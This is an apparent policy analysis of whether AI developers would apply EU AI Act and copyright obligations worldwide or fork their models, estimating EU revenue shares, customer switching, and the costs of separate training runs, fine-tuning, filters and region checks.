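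The court rejected this on 4 November 2025 because the model's weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions of the model that had produced images with its watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on infringing copies. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as evidence that the law is unsettled across Europe.

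British courts no longer follow EU copyright law automatically, so the ruling does not bind courts in Munich. Under the ruling, a developer could train a model in America on whatever data American law allows, then sell it in London without changing the dataset. Developers would like to be able to do the same in the EU.

#### Like Company v Google

In the EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, including one about plans to move dolphins (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller.

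Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the Court not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his opinion.

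The exception has two conditions, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid opt-out. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use might count if current crawlers can interpret it reliably.

If the judges agree, a developer could train inside the EU on everything except reserved works and material from illegal sources. It would then have less need for a separate European dataset than if training required a licence for every work. But the more kinds of opt-out the Court accepts, the more works the developer would have to leave out.

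The other half of the opinion concerns the news articles that Gemini looks up on the web while it answers a question. Szpunar thought this could infringe publishers' rights if the answer copied an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Google could make a separate EU version by changing how Gemini uses news in Europe, without retraining the model or changing its American answers.

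The judges are still deliberating. They don't have to follow the opinion and may leave the dispute over Recital 106 unresolved. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) places training outside the EU among the hypothetical questions and gives only provisional views on some of them. If the Court declines to answer the questions about training, developers will have to wait for another case.

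#### The American fair-use decisions

American law has no general opt-out from training. It allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much someone copies and the effect on the work's market. The best-known decisions on AI training come from trial courts in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, a judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence in February. Ross had copied a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing search tool, which was not a generative model. Ross appealed.
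- In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a judge in San Francisco ruled in June that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each.
- In *Kadrey v Meta*, another judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta two days later. The judge blamed the authors' weak evidence and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones.

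These decisions don't bind other American courts, but *Bartz* in particular leaves developers more freedom than EU law does. A company can buy a novel and train on it in California even if its author has opted out. That freedom would give a separate American dataset its value. It doesn't safely extend to pirated books, and after a $1.5 billion settlement, developers have a strong reason under American law to avoid pirate libraries. If they now avoid them worldwide, the EU deserves little of the credit.

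### How much quality a model loses

Developers would have little reason to train a second model if the reserved works barely improved it. The amount of reserved text has grown quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a large public collection of web text that many developers have used. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to bar AI crawlers from about 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text. If the Court of Justice accepted terms of use as opt-outs, a developer might lose several times as much data as under robots.txt alone.

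Fan and colleagues' *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without pages from websites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those pages made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge. When the researchers also excluded major publishers, the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The researchers also tried adding copyrighted material later in training, as a developer would if it created separate versions partway through, and concluded that this could help in such fields.

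This is the best available evidence for a single model, but the models tested were tiny by 2026 standards. A leading developer has already used most of the good public text it can find, so losing some of it might matter more. The number of opt-outs has also grown since January 2025. A general-knowledge test can also miss gaps that a paying customer would notice, such as a chatbot's limited knowledge of recent medical journals.

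Two larger projects suggest that a developer can exclude a great deal of training data and still have a useful model. The *Common Pile* (2025) used only openly licensed and public-domain text, a far stricter limit than EU law sets. Its models of seven billion parameters performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which were two or more years old by then. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with versions of up to 70 billion parameters. They applied websites' opt-outs even to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. Apertus did well against other models with fully public training data but was well behind the best commercial models, whose developers had far more computing power. Neither project can show how much of the remaining gap came from the missing works.

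Economic studies don't settle the question either. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that the EU's opt-out gives up some of the growth that an unrestricted exception could bring. But it also calls the opt-out a balanced approach, provided that publishers use standard machine-readable signals. Meta would probably not welcome that conclusion if it expected opt-outs to ruin its models.

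No developer is widely known to have trained a second large model so that it could respect opt-outs in Europe and ignore them elsewhere. Outsiders might not notice such a model, since the Act requires a training-data summary only for the model sold in the EU. Apertus, by contrast, was trained with one set of opt-outs for users in every country. But its makers are publicly funded and wanted to show that a compliant model was possible, so they had less to lose than a company whose customers could switch to a rival trained on more data.

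## Estimating market size and how customers respond

The more a developer earns from EU customers, the more reason it has to stay and comply. Its earnings elsewhere matter too, because they would have to cover the cost of any separate version. Both depend on how customers react when a model becomes more expensive, more cautious or slightly less capable.

### The 2022 estimates

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung found no rigorous estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market, so they compared three rough ones:

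- Spending on AI. The research firm IDC put European spending at about $17 billion in 2021, out of $85 billion worldwide, or 20%. Its figure covers the whole continent, including Norway and Switzerland.
- Software sales. The Commission assumed that the EU's share of AI was the same as its share of software, about 22%.
- Economic output. The EU produced about 15% of world GDP in 2021.

They concluded that the EU's share was probably no lower than 15%. They warned that the spending figure might be too low because it includes money spent on developing AI as well as using it, and the United States may do more of the developing. A developer deciding whether to stay in Europe cares only about what Europeans pay to use its models.

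These estimates predate ChatGPT and cover all kinds of AI. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as much as IDC's figure for all of Europe in 2021.

### What the EU is worth to Anthropic

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are the best recent evidence of where a leading developer's revenue comes from. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a news item on a Chinese financial site, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (东方财富网, 2026). *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports total revenue of $4.6 billion that year. Customers outside the United States therefore paid about $1.5 billion, and those in the EU must have paid less.

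The 2022 estimates look a little high for Anthropic. If the EU provided 22% of its revenue, two-thirds of its foreign revenue would come from the EU, leaving one-third for Britain, Japan, India, Canada and everywhere else. A more plausible guess for the EU's share is a quarter to a half of foreign revenue, or about 8% to 17% of total revenue.

Anthropic has grown so fast that the 2025 amounts are already out of date. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report of roughly $17 billion in third-quarter revenue, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If the foreign share has not changed, EU revenue would be about $5.7 billion to $11.3 billion a year.

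Profit is a better measure than revenue, because a company that leaves the EU also stops paying to serve Europeans. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research profile, computing cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. Some of that computing was unrelated to serving customers, so if Europeans cost as much to serve as anyone else, Anthropic would keep at least 42% of what they pay, or about $2.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year, before sales staff and other expenses.

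Few compliance programmes would cost that much. The Center for AI Policy also expected EU revenue to exceed compliance costs in most cases. But the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company of this size, that would be about $2 billion, or most of a year's EU profit at the low end of the range.

The EU may also be worth more to a model provider than the amount it bills customers there. Suppose an American software company builds a coding tool on Claude and sells it in Germany. Anthropic may record the company's payments as American revenue, but would lose part of that revenue if Claude became unavailable in the EU. According to 东方财富网, about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through partners such as Amazon and Google, so the company that pays Anthropic is often not the one that uses the model.

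### Why the other developers are harder to estimate

For Anthropic's main rivals, the available figures are worldwide totals. Sacra's *OpenAI* and Searchlab (2026), a collection of company statistics, give OpenAI's revenue, and Sacra gives the numbers of users:

| Developer | Worldwide figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $12.4 billion | Revenue from January to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $50 billion | Annualised revenue in October 2026 |
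| OpenAI | More than 1 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2026 |
| Google | More than 1 billion | Monthly users of the Gemini app in August 2026 |

Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is well above actual sales at a company that is growing quickly. The October figure comes from the Financial Times, but an earlier Axios report put it about $20 billion higher. Using the Financial Times figure, an EU share of 8% to 22% would be worth about $4 billion to $11 billion a year to OpenAI.

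User numbers are a poor guide to revenue, because a student in Lyon who uses ChatGPT for free counts as much as a paying subscriber in Chicago. According to Searchlab, ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and in Europe in August. Until then, free users in Europe cost OpenAI money and brought in no advertising income. Advertising makes the EU more valuable to OpenAI even if it gains no more users there.

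Google's stake in Europe is hard to separate from the rest of its business because it builds Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. If it withdrew Gemini from the EU, it would have to remove features from products that Europeans already use, and some users might switch to a competitor's phone or search engine.

A developer that publishes its models' weights may lose less by excluding the EU from its licence than its popularity in Europe suggests. For example, independent hosting companies can run the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's models and charge for them, so a European business may depend on a Moonshot model while paying Moonshot little or nothing.

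### Why revenue outside the EU matters separately

A company's EU revenue in absolute terms determines whether it can afford to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of small firms that earn 60% of their profits in the EU but may still earn too little there to cover the fixed costs. They also cite a survey in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the GDPR. A start-up with $2 million in European sales could lose money by staying in the EU market if complying with the AI Act cost a similar amount.

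Revenue outside the EU determines whether a company can afford a separate EU version. If dropping some EU safeguards raised revenue outside Europe by 1%, Anthropic would gain about $600 million a year at its third-quarter pace, enough to pay for a good deal of extra engineering. A start-up with $4 million in sales outside Europe would gain $40,000, less than one engineer's salary, so it would sell one product everywhere or leave the EU market.

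Growth therefore has two opposite effects on a large developer. Anthropic earned seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. If the EU's share stayed the same, Anthropic would now lose about seven times as much revenue by leaving the EU, but any sales lost by offering the EU version everywhere would also be about seven times as large. Whether that makes a separate EU version more attractive depends on how fast the cost of building one has grown. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a larger market outside the EU to weaken the Brussels Effect for this reason.

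### How elasticity works

Elasticity is how strongly demand or supply changes when price or quality changes. If a developer raises its price by 1% and sales fall by 2%, the price elasticity of demand is −2, and revenue falls by about 1%:

1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898

If a 1% price rise cut sales by only 0.5%, revenue would rise by about 0.5%. Economists call demand inelastic in this case, and elastic when sales fall by a larger percentage than the price rises.

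For AI models, quality probably matters more than price, because most of the EU duties add little to the cost of serving each extra user. Customers notice if a model refuses a legitimate request, knows less about recent medical journals or is released three months late.

Customers' response also depends on whether one developer changes its model or all of them do. If every model became 5% worse at programming, most software companies would go on using AI. If only Claude became worse, many would move some work to GPT. Rivals face the same rules within the EU but may not elsewhere.

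### Whether EU customers would go elsewhere

A law firm in Munich that dislikes a model's new safeguards can use AI less, download an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, or have colleagues in New York do the work. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European consumers were unlikely to move their AI use abroad. They expected any fall in European use to come slowly, as developers brought fewer products to the EU.

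If the Munich firm did move work to New York, the developer would keep the customer and its worldwide revenue would stay the same. Less of that revenue would come from the EU, so leaving the EU would cost the developer less.

Large businesses seem willing to pay for the models they rely on. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers. Overall, demand responded weakly to price. Companies with critical tasks paid for expensive models, while hobbyists and developers running automated processes moved to cheap ones. When a capable model became very cheap, people found so many new uses for it that total consumption rose.

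This evidence is about price, compares different models, and isn't specific to Europe. An expensive model may be popular because it is better, so the evidence doesn't show how many customers would stay if the same model became more expensive or less useful. But it makes a sudden collapse in European demand unlikely, since businesses that already pay several times the lowest available price are unlikely to give up AI over a few extra refusals.

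### How easily other customers switch

Customers outside the EU have more choice. A programmer who uses the OpenRouter marketplace can switch between developers' models by changing a line in a settings file. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers adopted the new models quickly, and demand for them levelled off within a few weeks. Some releases mainly drew customers from existing models, while others mainly increased total use.

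Many customers still kept using the same models, although switching seemed easy. Programming tools and apps for role-playing with fictional characters made up an unusually large part of the traffic, so the results may not apply to banks or hospitals.

#### Cheap open-weight models

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in which closed models, whose weights aren't public, handled about 80% of tokens from May to September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23% of tokens, although the laboratories' total traffic was still growing.

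The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out other companies' closed models. Both also measure tokens rather than spending. If the 2025 prices still applied, and all other traffic cost as little as open models did, the four laboratories' 23% of tokens would account for about 71% of spending. The laboratories seem to have lost a lot of low-priced work but kept much of the expensive work.

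A developer that applies EU safeguards worldwide is therefore most at risk of losing price-sensitive customers, who have already shown that they will leave. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. A company like Cursor can adapt an open model to its needs and no longer depends on a supplier's decisions about filters or refusals.

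#### Competition between the leading laboratories

Customers also move between the most expensive models. OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic, according to PitchBook's investment analysis *OpenAI* (2026). Sacra notes that companies often pay both developers and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

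Both companies have also had to compete on price. OpenAI has cut its API prices aggressively. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported that new model pricing and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% over the same period because customers used its models much more.

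Rapid growth in spending makes it hard to tell how many customers a developer would lose with a stricter model. According to Sacra, Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. If a new filter drove away 3% of their work, total spending would not reveal the loss. Only the developer could detect it, by testing the filter on some customers and not others.

Many businesses use several models, so a customer can react to a safeguard without cancelling its account. If Claude refuses some of a security company's requests, the company can send just those to another model and keep using Claude for the rest. A narrow filter on virology or hacking would then cost the developer only a small part of its revenue. But all of that revenue would be at risk if a rule made the whole model weaker, as a strict ban on training with works whose owners have reserved their rights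 might.

Ordinary users have more reason to stay with a provider than API customers do, because switching may mean losing a chatbot that remembers their past conversations. Cloud platforms can make switching easier for businesses. Google's cloud offers both Claude and Gemini, so a customer there can change models without finding a new supplier.

### Whether buyers value compliance

Compliance could also attract customers if they see it as a sign of quality, like the EU's CE safety mark. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the spread of the Act's transparency duties would depend partly on whether customers saw disclosure this way.

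Business buyers want some kinds of assurance. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on servers in the United States and promise to retain no customer data. They presumably advertise this because some customers care where a Chinese model runs. Large organisations that buy Claude also ask about security controls and data handling, according to Sacra. Anthropic has tried to make trust a selling point with ordinary users too, promising in a Super Bowl campaign that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

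None of this is evidence that buyers value compliance with the AI Act. Hosting a model on a server in Virginia addresses worries about Chinese access to data, and the absence of advertisements has nothing to do with a model's systemic risks. A company can care a great deal about keeping its contracts confidential and very little about whether the developer has tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons. A leak would hurt the company directly, whereas most of the harm from a weapon would fall on other people.

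The OpenRouter figures offer a rough test of whether customers value a signature on the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not. The American laboratories' share of tokens still fell sharply, which suggests that customers there did not value a signature highly. But the price difference was so large that it could have hidden a modest preference for compliant models, and customers who send routine work to the cheapest model are the least likely to read a safety framework.

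Some paying customers want what safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic found that customers it had flagged for violating its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those violations were dangerous, since some may have only broken commercial terms. But EconoTimes notes that the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so the preference for a laxer product matters commercially.

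Businesses that operate in several countries are a better argument for the EU version. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If an American team and a German team work for the same client, two versions of the model could give them different answers to the same question, and the firm would have to track who may use which version. Such a customer may prefer one compliant model even if it sees no prestige in EU law. An American software company that hopes to sell in France next year may also prefer one, to avoid rebuilding its product on another version.

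To properly measure whether buyers see EU compliance as a sign of quality, a developer would have to offer them two equally capable models at the same price and tell them that only one met the EU's rules. Without such a comparison, a developer would be unwise to count on customers in Texas paying more for EU compliance. Customers in São Paulo or Seoul might pay more if their governments or large employers come to treat the Code as a mark of good practice.

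### When developers delay or withhold a model

Supply can also be elastic, because a developer that finds the EU less profitable can release models there later, offer fewer of them or stop investing in its European business.

*Demand for LLMs* suggests that delaying a European launch is expensive. If customers adopt a new model within a few weeks, a developer that launches in Europe three months late misses almost three months of full demand. It loses less if Europeans keep paying for its older model while they wait, and more if a rival launches on time, because some customers will have switched to the rival before the delayed model arrives.

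A developer with more customers than its chips can serve loses little revenue by delaying an EU launch, because it can use the chips reserved for Germany, for example, to serve people in Ohio. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra. While the shortage lasts, EU revenue overstates what the company would lose by leaving the EU.

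The pressure reverses once new data centres open, because companies then need customers to pay for them. Deutscher reported that in June Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing over ten years, 80% of it under contracts that it couldn't cancel or that required payment even if the capacity went unused. By November its commitments had reached about $895 billion. A company with commitments this large might make Europeans wait a few months for a product, but it would find it much harder to give them up as customers for good.

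Smaller developers have fewer such commitments and less EU revenue to lose. They are also the least able to spread the cost of lawyers and outside evaluators over many customers, so the models most likely to disappear from Europe are those with few European users. If those models left, the big companies would have a larger share of the EU market and even more reason to stay.

### How rivals can make a strict standard cheaper

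How much a developer loses by offering a safer model abroad depends on what its competitors do. Suppose three developers each earn $1 billion a year outside the EU from computer-security work. EU safeguards make their models less useful for this work, and a second version without the safeguards would cost each developer $500 million a year.

If all three developers apply the safeguards worldwide, customers have no better model to switch to. Most stay, and each developer loses perhaps $200 million. None would spend $500 million to recover that amount, so the safeguards spread.

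Now suppose one developer offers an unrestricted version outside the EU. It could win all the security work, worth $3 billion. The other two would each lose $1 billion, so spending $500 million to win it back would make sense. If both did so, each of the three would have $1 billion in revenue and have spent $500 million. Although each had a reason to drop the safeguards, all three would be $300 million worse off than if they had kept them.

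In this example, the common standard could also break down without any rival abandoning it first. If the safeguard were a simple filter and a second version cost only $10 million, each developer would gain by switching the filter off abroad even while the others kept theirs on. Convergence among rivals does most to sustain a common standard when a second version is moderately expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung note that in a market with only a few large companies, each may also have more of a reputation to protect. The Code of Practice gives AI developers a public standard to settle on. The big American signatories can see each other's commitments and know that the AI Office is asking their rivals similar questions.

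But developers are reluctant to take some safety measures alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will take the other steps it groups under "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. These steps are broader than the EU's duties, but the reasoning is the same. A company will accept outside testers when customers barely notice them, but it is much less willing to slow down while its competitors don't.

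Open-weight models make it harder for developers to agree on safeguards. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all adopted the same ones, an American company could still run Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a local host or remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. An agreement among the three would protect them from losing customers only in work that open models can't yet do well enough. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, so Chinese developers now compete for large, complex tasks as well as cheap ones.

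## Costing a second version and comparing the options

The cost of a second version depends mainly on how late in production the two versions split. Suppose a developer loses $50 million a year by selling its EU-compliant model everywhere. It would not spend $500 million on a second model to avoid that loss, but it would spend $2 million on a way to switch off a filter outside Europe.

Researchers have published useful estimates of what it costs to train a model. Figures for what the AI Act costs a provider of general-purpose models are much harder to find, so any amount for testing, documents or filters has to be assumed. Most American companies in one survey expected to spend $1 million to $10 million on the GDPR, but that gives only a rough idea of the scale of the AI Act's costs.

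### Separate data and pre-training

An early fork is by far the most expensive, because the developer has to train a whole second model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4. The training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which works out to about $2 per chip-hour.

Training costs have risen quickly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. $500 million is a reasonable assumption for a leading model in 2026.

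It is far too high for smaller models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into money with this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum operations per second, a share known as utilisation, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3 per hour. With the Nvidia chip they use, pre-training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12 million to $56 million. A developer just above the threshold could therefore build a second model for a tenth or less of what a leading developer would pay, although it probably also earns much less from each model.

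Building a second model doesn't require repeating all the research behind the original. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for released models, and the rest paid for experiments, machine-generated data and models that OpenAI never released. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers. One of them, MiniMax, spent $141 million on research computing over a year, about 23% of it on final runs, so repeating all those runs would have cost about $32 million.

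But a restricted dataset might need some experiments of its own. Removing news sites and recent books may change the best mixture of the remaining data, and the developer would have to find the new mixture before committing months of computing to it.

Staff costs are harder to divide between two models. In Epoch's 2024 study, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, compared with 47% to 67% for hardware and 2% to 6% for energy. Much of the staff cost goes on working out how to build the model, which the developer needs to do only once. The second model would still need people to assemble its dataset, monitor the training run and fix problems. A hundred people at $500,000 each would add $50 million, a large sum for a start-up but only a tenth of the cost of the run.

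The developer would also have to test the second model from scratch, because safety tests on one set of weights don't show what another set can do. If the developer never offers that model in the EU, it can skip the EU paperwork, but it would still need tests and documents to comply with American law and to satisfy itself that the model is safe. It would then have two models to fix and improve. Siegmann and Anderljung note that AI products often improve as more people use them, because the developer learns from the additional data. Splitting users between two separately trained models would leave less data for improving each one.

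A second training run also takes chips away from other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that computing power was falling short of demand despite record spending on data centres. Computing took up nearly 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and at that ratio $500 million of computing corresponds to about $850 million of revenue. A developer that was already turning customers away might lose that much revenue by using the chips for a second model, so the run can cost more than its computing bill.

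### Separate fine-tuning

A developer can instead pre-train one network and fine-tune two copies of it. If the copies differ only in which requests they refuse, the extra training is short. We assume computing, engineers and tests together cost $5 million.

Fine-tuning isn't always this cheap. xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal, such as writing a working program, and developers increasingly use it to improve their models' abilities. If an EU rule affected an early stage of this training, the developer would have to repeat everything after it. A second version might then cost $100 million, though this figure is again an assumption.

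Two copies of one network can behave differently after different fine-tuning. Training an American copy to refuse fewer questions about hacking might also unintentionally worsen its medical advice. The developer therefore has to repeat at least the tests that the change could affect and document both copies. Making a separate copy saves little EU compliance work, since the Commission would probably treat the two as one model.

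Updates make a second version more expensive. Leading developers now improve their models every few months, and each improvement has to go into both copies. At four or five updates a year, a $5 million difference in fine-tuning costs becomes $20 million to $25 million a year. Engineers also have to check whether each new fault is in one copy or both.

### Separate filters and instructions

System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, for example to make a chatbot introduce itself as an AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies could use either these instructions or an on-screen notice to meet a rule requiring them to tell people they are talking to a machine. Using different instructions in Europe takes a few lines of code and some testing.

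A filter uses computing power on every request and blocks some harmless ones. If EU rules require the filter, the developer has to build it anyway, so building it is not a duplication cost. Limiting the filter to Europe adds costs because the developer needs a setting that recognises European requests, tests with the filter on and off, a longer description in its documents, and a few engineers to keep both versions working. The assumed total for this extra work is $2 million over the life of a model.

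Anthropic has sold two versions of one model in roughly this way since June 2026, though not because of EU law. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of companies that defend against cyberattacks or run infrastructure. Fable passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, along with some requests from people who might be trying to copy its abilities. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards.

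Anthropic made Fable 5's filters cautious so that it could release the model quickly, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic has continued to release two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September Fable 5.1 was on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. On 9 November Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one underlying model with different safeguards.

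A leading developer can therefore maintain two sets of safeguards while releasing a new model every ten to twelve weeks. But Anthropic sorts customers by how far it trusts them with dangerous abilities, and it can vet each organisation that applies for Mythos. A developer with a separate EU version would have to determine automatically which of its hundreds of millions of users are in the EU.

### Disabled features and blocked regions

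Tesla's reduced Autopilot for Europe is an even later fork. Tesla reduced it through a software update after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver-assistance systems, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Tesla didn't need a second factory, and a car's registration makes it fairly clear which rules apply. But the company still had to test the reduced version and keep it working with later software, and its European customers got a less useful car.

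An AI developer can do the same with a feature that the rest of the product doesn't depend on, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations. We assume this costs $500,000, mostly for engineers and tests. Removing a feature that the model has learned to rely on is harder. A model trained for months with constant access to a web browser may do badly without one, and the developer may have to fine-tune it again.

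Blocking all EU users is even cheaper. The developer needs a location check and some customer support staff, but no second model or further tests. It also loses its EU profit, but that is a cost of leaving the market, not of duplication. If the developer blocks only its newest model and keeps selling last year's model in the EU, it keeps part of that profit and still pays almost nothing for a second version, because the older model already exists.

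### Telling Europeans from everyone else

Every company that gives Europeans a different version of its product needs some way to identify them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost to depend partly on how the law divided responsibility among producers, distributors and customers. The cost is low if regulators accept a simple location check as a reasonable effort.

A stricter standard for excluding Europeans from the laxer version could cost more than the rest of a late fork. A European using a VPN looks like a user outside the EU, so a developer can be sure of excluding Europeans only if everyone who wants the laxer version proves where they live. For a developer with 500 million users outside the EU, these checks would cost $250 million at an assumed 50 cents each, half the price of a second pre-training run. In return, Americans would avoid a filter that many of them might never notice.

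Another difficulty with business customers is that the developer may not know where their users are. If an American software company sends its German users' requests through a server in Virginia, the developer sees only the server's location. The developer could require the company to label each request with the user's region and accept responsibility for mistakes. This costs the developer little, but it relies on the company to label requests accurately when it may prefer the unfiltered answers.

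These costs hardly affect a decision about a second pre-training run. A developer that already expects to spend $500 million won't change its mind over another $1 million for location checks. But if the separate version needs only a $2 million filter, the same $1 million raises its cost by half.

### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year outside the EU after the cost of serving its customers there. Anthropic was earning slightly more than this in early 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion and its computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the difference is nearly $15 billion a year. If 8% to 17% of that comes from the EU, about $12 billion to $13.5 billion comes from elsewhere, before subtracting the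 cost of sales staff and other expenses.

If the developer sells one product, it loses whatever profit compliance costs it abroad. If it sells two, it has to pay for the second version. It is equally well off either way when:

share of non-EU profit lost to compliance = cost of the second version ÷ (yearly non-EU profit × years on sale)

If the model is on sale for one year and earns $10 billion in profit outside the EU, a second pre-training run costing $500 million would use up 5% of that profit. One compliant product therefore earns more than two versions until compliance reduces profit outside the EU by over 5%. If the developer can confine a filter to the EU for $2 million, the break-even falls to 0.02%, and it would switch the filter off abroad if leaving it on cost more than 0.02% of profit there.

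The table applies the same calculation to each fork and to developers of different sizes. All the costs are assumptions.

| Second version | Cost | $10 billion a year, on sale for a year | $10 billion a year, on sale for six months | $1 billion a year, on sale for a year | $25 billion a year, on sale for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training | $500 million | 5% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
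| Fine-tuning repeated from an early stage | $100 million | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Different refusals only | $5 million | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| EU-only filter | $2 million | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| Feature disabled in the EU | $500,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.002% |

#### How long the model sells

If a model's commercial life falls from a year to six months, every break-even doubles, because the developer has half as long to earn back the cost of the second version. GPT-5 lasted only four months, which Epoch AI found was probably too short for its gross profit to cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its launch. With a four-month life, the break-even for separate pre-training is 15%.

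Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies to sell one version more often in industries that replace their products quickly, but their reason was that fast replacement gives companies less time to get used to making separate versions.

A single model's time on the market can understate how long either kind of fork stays useful, though. A developer may sell several named models built on one pre-trained network, in which case a second network also brings in revenue for longer than any one of them. A developer can also often reuse an EU-only filter's settings with its next model. If $2 million of work lasts for four models that each sell for six months, each model bears $500,000 of the cost and the break-even falls from 0.04% to 0.01%.

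#### How much the developer earns abroad

A developer with $1 billion of non-EU profit would need to lose half of it before a second pre-training run paid for itself, though the run would cost less if the developer's model were smaller. A developer making $25 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026 on the same reckoning, would need to lose only 2%.

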